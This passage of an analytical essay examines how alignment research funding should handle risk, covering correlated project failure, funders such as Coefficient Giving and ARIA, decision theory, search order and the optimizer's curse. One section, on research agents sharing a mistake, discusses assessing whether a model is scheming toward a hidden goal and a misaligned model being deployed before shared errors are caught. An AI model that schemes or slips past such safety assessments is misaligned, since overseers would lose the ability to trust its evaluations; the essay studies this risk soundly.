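For an optimist who starts from a 90% chance, the odds at x = 1 are 9 to 1. If the shared assumption is false, they fall to 9 to 1,024, a chance of 0.87%:

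0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 0.87% ≈ 10.8%

| What the thousand projects do | Starting from 1% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| All safe | 1% | 90% |
| Moderate gambles, independent | 1.2% | 88.5% |
| Moderate gambles, slightly correlated | 4.6% | 75% |
| Moderate gambles, one shared assumption | 10.0% | 10.8% |

In the slightly correlated case, every project depends on the same assumption, which is equally likely to be true or false. Each project has a 13% chance of success if the assumption is true and a 7% chance if it is false. The correlation between any two projects is then only 0.01, which would be very hard to notice. But a thousand projects form so many pairs that the variance is eleven times as large as it would be if the projects were independent.

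The size of a decision therefore doesn't by itself make the shape of the curve matter. On the pessimist's curve, safe projects would need to make 3% more progress to match independent moderate gambles, whether one person switches or everyone does. A funder of a thousand independent projects is in effect making a thousand small decisions. The exception is a field of a thousand large gambles, which don't average out even when they are independent, since their total has a standard deviation of 0.71.

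Shared risk is different, because a pessimist who directed the whole field could accept a gamble shared by all projects even if it cut mean progress to a fifth. If the shared assumption held, which has a 1 in 10 chance, each project would add 0.002 and total progress would reach 2. The overall chance of success would still be 9.1%. An optimist should give up a lot to avoid the same gamble.

The curve's shape can matter even when the chooser controls only some of the projects. If ten of the thousand projects share an assumption and the rest are safe, those ten are worth 38% more to the pessimist than ten safe projects. If a hundred share it, the overall chance of success rises from 1% to 8.8% on the pessimist's curve and falls from 90% to 84% on the optimist's.

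### Funders, laboratories and governments

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* treats a grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths as equal to one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The funder has no inherent preference for safe or risky work, but it sometimes favors safer grants because it suspects that its estimates are usually too optimistic. It expects a few successes to account for a disproportionate share of the good it does.

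In 2016, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was open to supporting work that was more than 90% likely to fail, and expected enormous successes to compensate for many failures. If a funder wants to prevent deaths and values each one equally, this reasoning works whether or not the grants fail together. For alignment grants, it matters whether they fail together, because they all feed into one value curve. Coefficient Giving doesn't discuss this in its statement. Fifty independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, would produce at least one success 99.5% of the time. If all fifty depended on the same assumption and so succeeded or failed together, the figure would be 10%.

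How much money goes to ambitious alignment research that might share an assumption? In the thread where Braun called for more ambition, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker could quickly think of around $40 million in grants over the previous year that met three criteria:

- The grants paid for technical research.
- The researchers were trying to reduce the risk of misalignment and knew the literature on LessWrong, an online forum about AI risk, very well.
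- They were using mathematical methods to strive for higher-assurance safety.

The grantmaker thought there were probably more such grants, and described the criteria as one of several reasonable definitions of ambitious work. Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more on such work.

That $40 million is about 2% of what the largest AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. If it bought 2% of the field's progress on average, but all of that progress depended on one assumption with a 1 in 10 chance of being true, it would be worth about twice as much to the pessimist as a certain 2%, and nearly 40% less to the optimist. Both differences would mostly disappear if the money went to many small independent projects. The criteria don't determine whether the projects would be independent. They all use mathematics and could all fail if useful theorems about real neural networks turn out to be unattainable,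 but they could also fail for unrelated reasons.

The total can't include the $160 million grant to Resolution, which is four times as large. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported the grant in July. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs, and Coefficient Giving is the only funder at the start.

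Resolution plans "a portfolio of theory and empirics bets, all of which could fail", and expects that success in any of them would increase confidence in alignment. This differs slightly from the model in the table, where contributions add up. If one success is enough, independent bets are better even for a pessimist. Five independent bets with a 10% chance each give a 41% chance of at least one success, compared with 10% if they all succeed or fail together. So a pessimist should want bets that succeed or fail together only if one success would leave the world far short and many successes would not.

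Most real portfolios are probably somewhere in between. Resolution also hopes that a partial success in one area will fill a gap left by a partial success in another, which is a reason to want several bets to succeed together. It intends to give a handful of research directors substantial autonomy to keep its bets different. It thinks that safety research at the AI companies has narrowed to too few bets, most of them purely empirical.

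Projects can also become correlated because the same few people select them. Mendel's *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) described a Coefficient Giving team with three grant investigators and over $140 million to give that year. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a later recruitment post, estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and fund dozens or hundreds of people. Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions, so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. If that investigator is mistaken about what makes alignment hard, a hundred otherwise unrelated projects could be wrong in the same way. Coefficient Giving does spread some of its risk by having one team plan for transformative AI within a few years while the others cover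 a range of possible dates.

Governments and laboratories face the same choice. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, lists 15 projects in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, with up to £500,000 for each. They include work on verifying hardware and on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. The programme assumes that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs may make AI safe. If that assumption is wrong, many of the 15 could disappoint together, though verified hardware might still be useful. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the British government's Alignment Project, partly to support approaches that researchers can pursue outside the big companies. On the optimist's curve, those approaches are a good reason to fund outsiders, even if outsiders make slightly less progress on average.

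### Research agents that share a mistake

AI agents could make correlated research much more common. Copies of one model may all find the same argument convincing, because they don't differ in training and temperament the way people do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) identifies three sources of correlation. Agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods and assumptions.

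Their main concern is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They imagine ten papers by AI agents that each give evidence that the next model is safe, and that all assume the same theory of model behavior. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but one in five if the only possible error is in the shared theory. In the second case, someone who assumes independence will be far too confident, even if every paper states its own uncertainty correctly.

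Shared errors are especially harmful here, because one sound paper that exposes a danger may be enough to stop a release, and a shared error can make every paper miss it. Bowkis and colleagues add that researchers can't rely on later work to correct the mistake, since a company may already have deployed the misaligned model. Adding papers doesn't help much if they all miss the same danger, and it makes the connections between papers harder to trace.

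Laboratories can end up in this position even when each one chooses sensibly for itself. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. Similarly, each laboratory may do best with the strongest available research agent, but if they all use it, the field loses the protection of having different agents.

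Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models may agree unusually often because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, so agreement doesn't prove that they depend on each other. If agents fail together because they share training data, a laboratory can reduce the risk by using a different model. But if the problem is harder than anyone realized, a different model will probably fail too, and the funder's projects will still tend to fail together.

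Chen and colleagues' experiments use fixed benchmarks, which would catch a shared mistake only if it lowered the score. Resolution, whose founders include Bowkis's coauthors Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, plans to have models check their work against models from other families and to test theoretical results with experiments.

### When many people reason alike

The funder's calculation also applies to a person who publishes career advice, because they can affect many projects by persuading readers. It is less clear whether it applies to an ordinary researcher who influences nobody but whose reasoning many others share.

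Suppose all thousand researchers have safe projects and the field is at the foot of the pessimist's curve. Each could switch to a gamble that depends on the same assumption. The assumption has a 1 in 10 chance of being true, and if it is, everyone who switched adds 0.005 to progress. On average, the gamble adds half as much as the safe project. If everyone switches, there is a 1 in 10 chance that progress reaches 5, and the chance of success rises from 1% to 10%. But if only one researcher switches, that researcher's expected gain falls from 69 millionths to 35 millionths.

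On a rule-based view, researchers should follow the rule that would work best if everyone in their position followed it, so they should all switch. But others may not follow the rule, and a researcher who switches while the other 999 don't halves the value of one project.

The evidential version doesn't need everyone to comply. *Evidential decision theory* ranks options by what one should expect given that one chooses them. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the choice brings about. They disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both the box and a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the box only if they foresaw that the player would leave the $1,000 behind. Evidential theory recommends taking only the box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. Causal theory recommends taking both, because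 the choice can't change what is already inside.

Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, applies evidential decision theory to moral choices. On this theory, a person who chooses a risky option learns that many similar people probably choose it too, and should therefore compare whole batches of risky and safe choices. If the results are independent and the batch is large enough, the option with the higher mean almost certainly does better. This agrees with the table, where a thousand independent moderate gambles do almost the same as a thousand safe alignment projects. So even when many people make the same choice, the shape of the value curve matters only if their results are also correlated.

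Wilkinson considers results that depend on one another. Averaging still works if the correlation fades between decision-makers who are far apart, which seems plausible for people scattered across an enormous universe. But the correlation doesn't fade among a thousand researchers on one planet who rely on the same assumption. An evidentialist among them could therefore have a reason to take the shared gamble despite its lower mean.

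Causal theorists reply that a single researcher still changes only one project. The other 999 researchers will do whatever they were going to do, and if they all stay with safe projects, switching does harm. But causal theorists can still take other people's likely choices into account. Once about two dozen others have switched, the next person has a causal reason to join them because of the covariance term: the new project will succeed in exactly the cases where the others have brought the world to a steeper part of the curve. The two theories therefore disagree only while too few people have switched, and recruiting the first two dozen, through a funder or a public agreement, could end the disagreement.

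Without such an agreement, a researcher might be unsure which decision theory is right. *The evidentialist's wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist in this position should usually follow evidential theory, even if they are much more confident in causal theory, because correlated decision-makers mean that more is at stake if evidential theory is right. In the example, a lone switch loses 34 millionths, while a switch by all thousand gains about 90,000.

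But that comparison assumes that all thousand researchers reason alike. On the pessimist's curve, about 45 people must switch together before the shared gamble is better than staying safe. Researchers read many of the same essays, but they also look for work that nobody else is doing, so one person's choice may be weak evidence about what the rest will choose. If one person's switch is evidence that only ten others will switch, the safe project is also the better choice under evidential theory.

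## Gambles that produce more progress on average

We chose the numbers so that the safe project, the moderate gamble and the large gamble all add 0.001 on average. Real long shots don't have the same average as safer projects. A risky idea can produce more progress on average than a cautious one because it is risky, and a risk-neutral researcher should then choose it, however small the project is.

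This doesn't contradict the linear argument, because there are two functions between an idea and the good it does. The first turns the idea into progress, and the second, the value curve, turns progress into value. If Y is the quality of an idea and g(Y) is the progress it produces, a small project's expected gain is roughly

V′(x) · E[g(Y)]

The linear argument treats only the value curve as a straight line, so g can still be curved. If g is convex, an idea of uncertain quality produces more progress on average than an idea of known quality with the same expected quality. Optimists and pessimists about alignment should still rank ideas in the same order, because the slope V′(x) multiplies every project's progress by the same number.

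People who say that only big successes matter could be talking about either function. They might mean that a mediocre idea adds nothing to what the field already has, which is a claim about g and a good reason to take risks. Or they might mean that a little progress does nothing for the world, which is a claim about V and gives a small project almost no reason to take risks.

### When only the best idea counts

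Some ideas compete to do the same job. If the field's best idea has quality M, measured in units of progress, a new one of quality Y adds

max(0, Y − M)

because the field can ignore an idea that is worse than what it has. Suppose M is 0.010.

| Idea | Possible quality | Mean quality | Mean progress added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.009 or 0.011, equally likely | 0.010 | 0.0005 |
| Bold | 0 or 0.020, equally likely | 0.010 | 0.005 |
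| Very bold | 0.020 with a chance of 1 in 10, otherwise 0 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The bold idea adds ten times as much progress as the cautious one, although their mean quality is the same. The very bold idea adds twice as much progress as the cautious one, although its mean quality is only a fifth as high. A success adds only 0.01, the same as in the moderate gamble, so the bend in the earlier logistic curves changes the bold idea's value by about 3%, and nearly all of its advantage comes from g.

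Averaging over an unknown threshold made the value curve nearly straight over the range a small project can affect. Averaging over an unknown M straightens g less, because ideas can differ in quality by as much as our guesses about M do. If M is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.020, the cautious idea adds 0.0025 on average and the bold one still adds 0.005, so the bold idea's advantage shrinks from tenfold to twofold.

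M should be the best idea the field would have without the project by the time the world needs it, which may be better than today's best. If M rises to 0.012, the cautious idea can't add anything, while the bold one still adds 0.004 on average.

But much research accumulates. If two safety tests find different faults, a company can use both, and the second test's contribution doesn't depend on its being better than the first. In that case g is a straight line, and a risky project has no advantage over a safe one that makes the same progress on average.

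### Which idea to try first

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman 1979) works out the best order in which to try competing ideas. In its example, a research department can develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and takes one period, after which it saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7.

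Even so, the department should start with omega. If omega succeeds, the department doesn't need to pay for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 on average, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

Weitzman's general rule gives each project a *reservation price*, z. This is the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and trying the project. If we ignore interest, z is the solution of

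c = E[max(0, Y − z)]

where c is the project's cost. The right-hand side is the formula for a new idea's expected progress, with z in place of M. A project's reservation price is therefore how good the field's best idea would have to be before the project stopped being worth its cost. The searcher tries the project with the highest z first, and stops when the best result so far exceeds the z of every project that remains. With interest included, z is about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha.

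How bad the results below z are makes no difference to the order, because the searcher can discard them. A wider spread of rewards tends to raise z. For a project that yields R with probability p and otherwise nothing,

z = (pR − c) / p

Take two projects that each cost 1 and have an expected reward of 2. One has a 50% chance of yielding 4, so its z is 2. The other has a 10% chance of yielding 20, so its z is 10, and the searcher should try it first.

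If all the projects lead to the same prize R, Weitzman's rule no longer favors long shots and picks the project with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. People who think of alignment as a single all-or-nothing prize are close to this case, so the rule gives them no reason to prefer an approach that is less likely to work.

The rule also assumes that the search can continue. If the department had time for only one project, alpha would be by far the better choice. Weitzman notes that a binding deadline favours less risky options. He adds that a cheap, low-risk project may be worth doing first if it provides benefits while the search goes on, as a modest safety method might do for AI systems already in use. A researcher with time for only one project before powerful AI arrives can follow the rule only if others in the field will try the alternatives should that project fail.

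### Do alignment researchers stack?

Alignment research is mostly parallel, with people trying several ideas at once. Weitzman left out parallel search and thought it very hard to model well.

In 2023, Nate Soares argued that alignment researchers don't *stack*, meaning that people with their own visions of how to solve alignment each pursue a separate approach, and adding more of them doesn't complete any approach much sooner. In his deliberately crude toy model, every approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of work on it. The solution therefore arrives 30 years after the first person starts, whether there is one such person or a thousand.

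If Soares is right, we can't estimate a researcher's contribution by dividing the field's progress by the number of researchers, because someone who starts another 30-year path after the others adds nothing.

One commenter replied that many visions have a decent chance of succeeding much faster, so if the field pursues enough different ones, at least one will probably succeed quickly. Another commenter simulated taking the best of many draws from a *heavy-tailed* distribution, where a few results are enormously better than the rest, and found that the expected value of the best draw grew roughly in proportion to the number of draws.

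How fast the expected best of n draws grows with n depends on the tail of the quality distribution. If quality follows a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding a very high quality falls by a factor of 2^α each time that quality doubles. The expected best then grows roughly as n^(1/α), which is nearly linear if α is just above 1. An exponential distribution has a much thinner tail, so the expected best grows only as the logarithm of n.

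The table compares the expected best result of 1,000 researchers with that of 100. The last column shows how much one more researcher adds to the expected best result of a field of 1,000, as a percentage of the average share (the expected best result divided by 1,000).

| Distribution of quality | Best of 1,000 relative to best of 100 | One more researcher's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 8.1 times | 91% of the average share |
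| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 4.6 times | 67% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 3.2 times | 50% |
| Exponential | 1.4 times | 13% |

Nobody has measured α for alignment ideas. In the citation figures given earlier, the top 1% of authors got 21% of citations, which fits a Pareto distribution with α of about 1.5. This is only weak evidence, because an author's citations are a poor measure of how good their best idea is.

In all four cases an additional researcher's mean contribution is positive, so "not stacking" makes that contribution smaller but not worthless. But with a heavy tail, most of the mean comes from a small chance of a very large result. If that result is so large that the value curve is not roughly straight across it, we have to use the direct calculation for breakthroughs instead of the linear estimate.

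The commenter who ran the simulation acknowledged that the heavy-tail reply doesn't remove Soares's concern about time. If every path takes at least 30 years and powerful AI arrives in 10, adding more paths doesn't help. But suppose each path has an independent 1% chance of reaching a solution within 10 years. A hundred paths then give a 63% chance of at least one solution, and one more path adds about 0.37 percentage points. Soares and his critics therefore disagree about whether the chance of a quick success on any one path is small or practically zero.

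### Dropping failures and expanding successes

A researcher who can tell early that an idea is failing doesn't have to spend the whole year on it. Suppose each of the running examples takes a year, and the first tenth of the year is a pilot that shows whether the idea will work. If it won't, the researcher spends the other nine tenths on safe work, which adds 0.0009. The moderate gamble then adds, on average,

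0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0009 = 0.00181

| Project | Mean without a pilot | Mean with a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Even chance of 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.00145 |
| Moderate gamble | 0.001 | 0.00181 |
| Large gamble | 0.001 | 0.00190 |

With a pilot, the moderate gamble is 81% better than the safe project, which always works and so gains nothing from a pilot. Moving to the large gamble adds only another 5%. A pilot saves at most nine tenths of a year, and it already saves most of that on average for the moderate gamble, which fails nine times in ten.

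Expanding a success can be worth more than abandoning a failure. Suppose the pilot succeeds and four colleagues switch to the idea, each adding 0.01 instead of the 0.001 they would have added with safe work. This adds 0.036 with a 1 in 10 chance, which raises the moderate gamble's mean from 0.0018 to 0.0054. It works only if their results add up, and not if all five people would make the same discovery.

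Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly recommends starting on a problem with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new methods only if those fail. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (boristhebrave, 2025) describes the same habit during a sabbatical spent on independent research. Several projects led to useful results, and boristhebrave dropped others quickly.

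Shaposhnik (2025) added pilots to Weitzman's problem by letting the searcher open a box partway at a lower cost. The analysis includes a hardness result, so a rule as simple as Weitzman's probably doesn't cover every case.

Not knowing how difficult a problem is makes it harder to decide when to drop an idea. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a person who can spend resources to think of new approaches and has to divide a fixed amount of effort among them. A flawed approach never works, while a valid one produces a breakthrough at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. When no breakthrough has come for a while, the person can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

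If the difficulty is known, the best policy is to work on each approach for a fixed amount of time, drop it if it hasn't succeeded, and never return to it. If the difficulty is unknown, the best policy is to return to abandoned approaches. The person works on the first approach up to some limit, gives the second the same amount of effort, and then works on both together before looking for a third. The more approaches the person has, the more effort each one gets before they look for another.

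In one of Wu's examples, an approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a valid approach works twice as fast if the problem is easy. The person works on the first approach until time 1.06, works on the second until 2.12, and then splits effort between the two until 2.25. By Wu's formulas, if the first approach hasn't worked by time 1.06, the chance that it is valid has fallen to 41%. If the second hasn't worked by 2.12 either, the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 69%. The chance that the first approach is valid then rises back to 43%, because its failure is more likely to be due to the problem being hard.

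So early failures are weaker evidence in alignment than in a field where people know how hard the problems are, and researchers should keep good records of what they abandon. Wu also found that an entrepreneur who depends on an investor tends to spend longer on each approach and try fewer new ones than would be best for the two of them together. If alignment researchers behave similarly, they will get less out of risky ideas than the pilot calculation suggests.

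### What others learn from a failure

A failed project can still add progress if it saves other people from trying the same thing. Suppose five other researchers would each have spent half a year on the moderate gamble's idea, but they read about its failure and do safe work instead. Together they add 0.0025 to progress. Since the gamble fails nine times in ten, publishing its failures adds 0.00225 on average, more than twice what its successes seemed to add.

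However, the same assumption lowers the credit for a success. If five other people were about to try the idea, one of them would probably have made it work, so the first researcher only sped up the discovery. A researcher who tries an idea that nobody else would have tried gets full credit if it works and hardly any if it fails.

The value of a failure also depends on how surprising it is. When an idea with a 1 in 500 chance fails, others lower their estimate from 0.2% to zero, which changes few plans. The failure of an idea that half the field believed in could change many. This favors projects with uncertain results over both the safe project, which always works, and the large gamble, which nearly always fails.

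Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should begin with a project whose reward is highly correlated with those of the other projects, because its result reveals more about them. An early test of an assumption that many alignment projects share would therefore be valuable even if it produced no useful method.

This only works if researchers share their failures. For example, boristhebrave published the dropped projects that still contained useful lessons, even though the results were mostly negative.

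### Harm, slow feedback and overestimates

The formula max(0, Y − M) assumes that a bad idea does no harm. That is reasonable for a proof that doesn't work. But a flawed method might convince a company that a dangerous model is safe, and the field can't simply discard that result. If the bold idea in the first table reduces progress by more than 0.009 when it fails, the cautious idea is better, even though the bold one still succeeds half the time.

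Weitzman's model can include a chance that a project causes a catastrophic accident, which ends the search and cancels every reward. For the project that costs 1 and has a 10% chance of yielding 20, a 10% chance of an accident lowers the reservation price from 10 to about 4.2. The reservation price drops by much more than the expected reward, which falls by only 10%, because an accident also removes the chance to try something else.

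Slow feedback also weakens the case for risk. If the moderate gamble's pilot takes half a year instead of a tenth of a year, the gamble's mean falls from 0.00181 to 0.00145. A quick but unreliable pilot lowers the mean too, to about 0.00139 if good ideas pass 80% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time. If the researcher can't tell whether an idea is good until the end of the year, the mean falls back to 0.001.

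Some research gets harder to evaluate as it becomes more realistic. Braun, who called for more ambitious safety research in the thread mentioned earlier, noticed this after moving from toy models to real ones. Experiments on toy models had taken less than an hour and produced fairly concrete measurements, while those on real models took over three hours and produced less clear ones.

There is also the *optimizer's curse*. If we estimate the value of many options with some error and choose the one with the highest estimate, we will tend to choose one we have overestimated. *Question*, a forum post by someone at a charity that works on biological risks, used a small simulation to compare 1,000 ordinary charities, 50 global health charities and 20 existential-risk charities. The existential-risk charities varied most in quality and were the hardest to measure. The charity that looked best really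 was the best, but the one that looked second-best wasn't especially good, and those that looked fourth- to sixth-best were terrible.

Similarly, suppose a researcher can choose between the safe project and ten long shots. The long shots' true mean contributions are normally distributed, with an average of 0.0008 and a standard deviation of 0.0005. The researcher estimates each of these means with an independent error and picks the long shot with the highest estimate.

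| Standard deviation of the error | Average estimate for the chosen long shot | Its true mean contribution, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00157 | 0.00157 |
| 0.0005 | 0.00189 | 0.00134 |
| 0.002 | 0.00397 | 0.00099 |

As the estimates become less accurate, the chosen project's estimated value rises while its actual value falls. In the last row, its estimated value is about four times that of a safe project, but its actual value is slightly less than that of one safe project.

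The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for that kind of project. Half of the apparent advantage over the average is real if the errors have the same standard deviation as the true values, but only a seventeenth is real if the errors' standard deviation is four times as large. The curse doesn't rule out long shots. In the middle row, the best-looking long shot is still 34% better than the safe project, even though the researcher overestimates it.

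The correction requires knowing how much progress long shots make on average, and few long shots in alignment have been finished. *Question* adds that our prior beliefs can have the same biases as our estimates, in which case adjusting the estimates towards those beliefs doesn't help much.

### The exchange about ambition

Dan Braun's thread is an example of this among people who know the field. Braun called for more ambition and celebrated researchers whose ambitious directions hadn't worked out, or hadn't yet. He ended by thanking them for "your +EV", meaning the positive expected value of their work.

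The main critic asked which research directions Braun was glad people had pursued, given what they knew at the time. The critic's example was the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and hopes to use them to detect misalignment. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director calls this "an ambitious bet", so the critic did not object to long shots in general.

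The critic's complaint that interpretability had kept people from better work was about how much progress interpretability produces on average. The critic wished interpretability researchers had either become pragmatic sooner or been much more careful in their claims about progress on their ambitious goals. The critic also thought LessWrong readers were too credulous about novel ambitious directions, meaning that they overestimated long shots.

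In reply, Braun gave four examples of ambitious work that he thought had, or had once had, high expected value:

- some interpretability research, though not minor improvements to existing tools or applications of them to new problems
- deep learning theory, which tries to explain mathematically how neural networks learn
- agent foundations, the study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions
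- Steven Byrnes's work on AI that resembles the human brain

The critic was glad that Byrnes was doing this work and appreciated that people had tried agent foundations in the past, but wasn't excited about encouraging more people to do deep learning theory or agent foundations. These judgments are consistent if a first attempt teaches the field something that a tenth wouldn't.

Other participants raised similar points. One thought that trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because it closes people off from interesting directions they don't yet know how to scale up. This commenter preferred what they called creative and beautiful research, and gave two examples by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Another observed that people with ambitious programs tend to have less research experience, although experience is very important for doing such work well. A third thought that only a few dozen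 people could seriously evaluate many of the ambitious proposals, and that those people often had strong opinions of their own. If so, the estimates have large errors, which makes the optimizer's curse stronger.

One commenter pointed out that the median safety researcher is probably new to the field and shouldn't be much more ambitious, and that narrow projects provide quick feedback. Braun agreed that narrow research was valuable and said he encouraged it, especially for new researchers. A year of narrow work may also improve all their later ideas.

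As Braun suspected, he and the critic disagree about expected value, which depends on how much progress particular kinds of research produce and what the same people would otherwise have done. Neither argued that a wide spread of outcomes is good in itself, or that alignment is so close to all-or-nothing that modest results are worthless. Learning that the value curve was convex would change their estimates for a project of ordinary size by a few percent, but they disagree about whether the field should have done so much interpretability research at all. Evidence about what that research has made possible, and what its researchers would have worked on instead, would do much more to settle the matter.

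## Agents who are not neutral about risk

The linear argument assumes that people rank projects by the expected value of the world's outcome. Such people are neutral about risk and don't care who improves the outcome. Many conscientious people differ in one or both of these ways.

### Disliking risk in the world's outcome

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, doesn't require risk neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that a person who cares only about total welfare may maximise the mean of any increasing function of it, so twice the welfare need not have twice the utility. If the person dislikes risk, this function, u, is concave.

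This person's value curve is u(V(x)) instead of V(x), and a small project still moves the world only a short way along it. The ratio of curvature to slope, which the smallness test uses, becomes

V″/V′ + (u″/u′) · V′

The added term is negative, so risk aversion makes a convex curve less convex and a concave curve more concave. Suppose V measures how good the future is as a fraction of the best possible future, and u is the square root. On the pessimist's logistic curve, the ratio at x = 1 then falls from 6.79 to 3.36. The moderate gamble's advantage over the safe project falls from about 3% to 1.5%, both too small to affect a real decision.

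If the future can only be good or bad, risk aversion makes no difference. A project then matters only through its effect on the probability of the good outcome, and cautious and bold people both want that probability to be as high as possible.

### A penalty that doesn't shrink

Some theories allow a stronger kind of caution. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) uses *risk-weighted expected utility*, which lets people give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. The calculation starts with the worst possible outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function h of the probability of doing at least that well. For a risk-neutral person, h(p) = p. A cautious person might have h(p) = p², which counts an 80% chance of an improvement as 64% and a 40% chance as 16%.

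Buchak's example is a trip to the beach, which is worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot weather, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. The mean is 4, but the cautious person values the trip at

2 + 0.64 × (3 − 2) + 0.16 × (6 − 3) = 3.12

We can apply the same function to research, assuming that value rises linearly with progress and that we know exactly what the rest of the field will deliver. The moderate gamble has a 1 in 10 chance of adding 0.01, so the cautious person values it at 0.1² × 0.01 = 0.0001. The safe project is worth 0.001, or ten times as much. If we divide every contribution by ten, the values fall to 0.00001 and 0.0001, and the safe project is still worth ten times as much.

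This is *first-order risk aversion*, where the penalty for risk shrinks only in proportion to the size of the gamble. In the Arrow–Pratt approximation, the penalty shrinks with the square of the gamble's size, so it becomes negligible for small projects. For Buchak's cautious person, it never becomes negligible relative to the gamble, even if the value curve is straight.

### When everything else is uncertain too

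That calculation treated the project as the only source of uncertainty. Suppose instead that the rest of the field is equally likely to deliver anything from 0.5 to 1.5, whatever happens to the project. A small project then raises the chance of reaching almost every level in that range by about its mean contribution. The cautious person gives some of these increases more weight than others, but the weights average 1.

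| Project | Value if the field's progress is known | Value if it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Moderate gamble | 0.0001 | 0.00099 |
| Large gamble | 0.000002 | 0.00058 |

The penalty on the moderate gamble falls from 90% to about 1%. The large gamble still loses over 40%, because its half-unit of progress is large compared with the uncertainty about the field.

Buchak concludes that risk avoidance can be a good reason to divide a donation among several charities. The table suggests that this reason is weak for a small donor whose results are independent of how the world otherwise goes. But correlation still matters, because for a donor with h(p) = p², a little progress in the worse half of possible worlds counts three times as much as the same progress in the better half. Such a donor should favor projects that work when the field does badly.

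Economists have proved more general results about *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Almost all theories of rational choice, including Buchak's, imply that people should prefer the dominant option.

Pomatto and colleagues proved that whenever one gamble has a higher mean than another, and both means are finite, some independent background noise makes the first dominant. The difference between the means equals the difference between the two gambles' chances of reaching a level, summed over all levels. That sum is positive, and widely spread noise averages the differences at neighboring levels until the first gamble has the better chance of reaching every level. For this to hold at the extremes, the noise needs thick tails, meaning that huge deviations can't be too much rarer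 than slightly smaller ones.

The noise in this theorem is tailored to the two gambles, but the result still holds if more independent noise is added. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough to make accepting the gamble dominant, and 99% of that noise is an ordinary bell curve.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, found a condition that works without tailoring. The gamble X must be bounded and have a positive mean. The background risk must be independent of X and able to take any value, and its probability density g must be reasonably smooth and eventually decreasing. Accepting X is then dominant if

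R(X) ≤ S

Here R(X) measures the gamble's riskiness and is the positive number R for which E[e^(−X/R)] = 1. S measures the background risk and equals 1 divided by the highest value of g′/g. S is zero if the left tail gets thin too quickly, as it does for a normal distribution. If wealth can't fall below some floor, the thickness of the tail no longer matters, and accepting any gamble with a positive mean becomes dominant once we scale the gamble down far enough.

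The table gives the smallest standard deviation of background wealth at which everyone who respects dominance should accept an even bet. The Laplace and logistic distributions have exponential tails. The normal distribution has a mean of $100,000 and a floor at zero.

| Even chance of | Laplace | Logistic | Normal, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning $11 or losing $10 | $156 | $200 | $3,319 |
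| Winning $110 or losing $100 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| Winning $550 or losing $500 | $7,785 | $9,984 | $23,526 |

For comparison, a $100,000 investment in an American index fund has a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year. Yet when economists offered the $550 bet hypothetically to clients of an American bank, whose median wealth was over $10 million, 71% refused it.

Mu and colleagues conclude that people with realistic background risks can't refuse small favorable gambles while respecting dominance and taking their background risk into account. Since hardly anyone wants to give up dominance, they think people who refuse such gambles are probably *framing narrowly*, that is, judging each gamble as if it were the only risk they faced.

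### Do research projects meet the conditions?

For a researcher, the background risk is uncertainty about the rest of the field's progress, and X is the extra progress from choosing a risky project instead of a safe one. If the risky project dominates in total progress, everyone who thinks more progress is better should choose it, whether their value curve is convex, concave or a step, and however much they dislike risk in the world's outcome.

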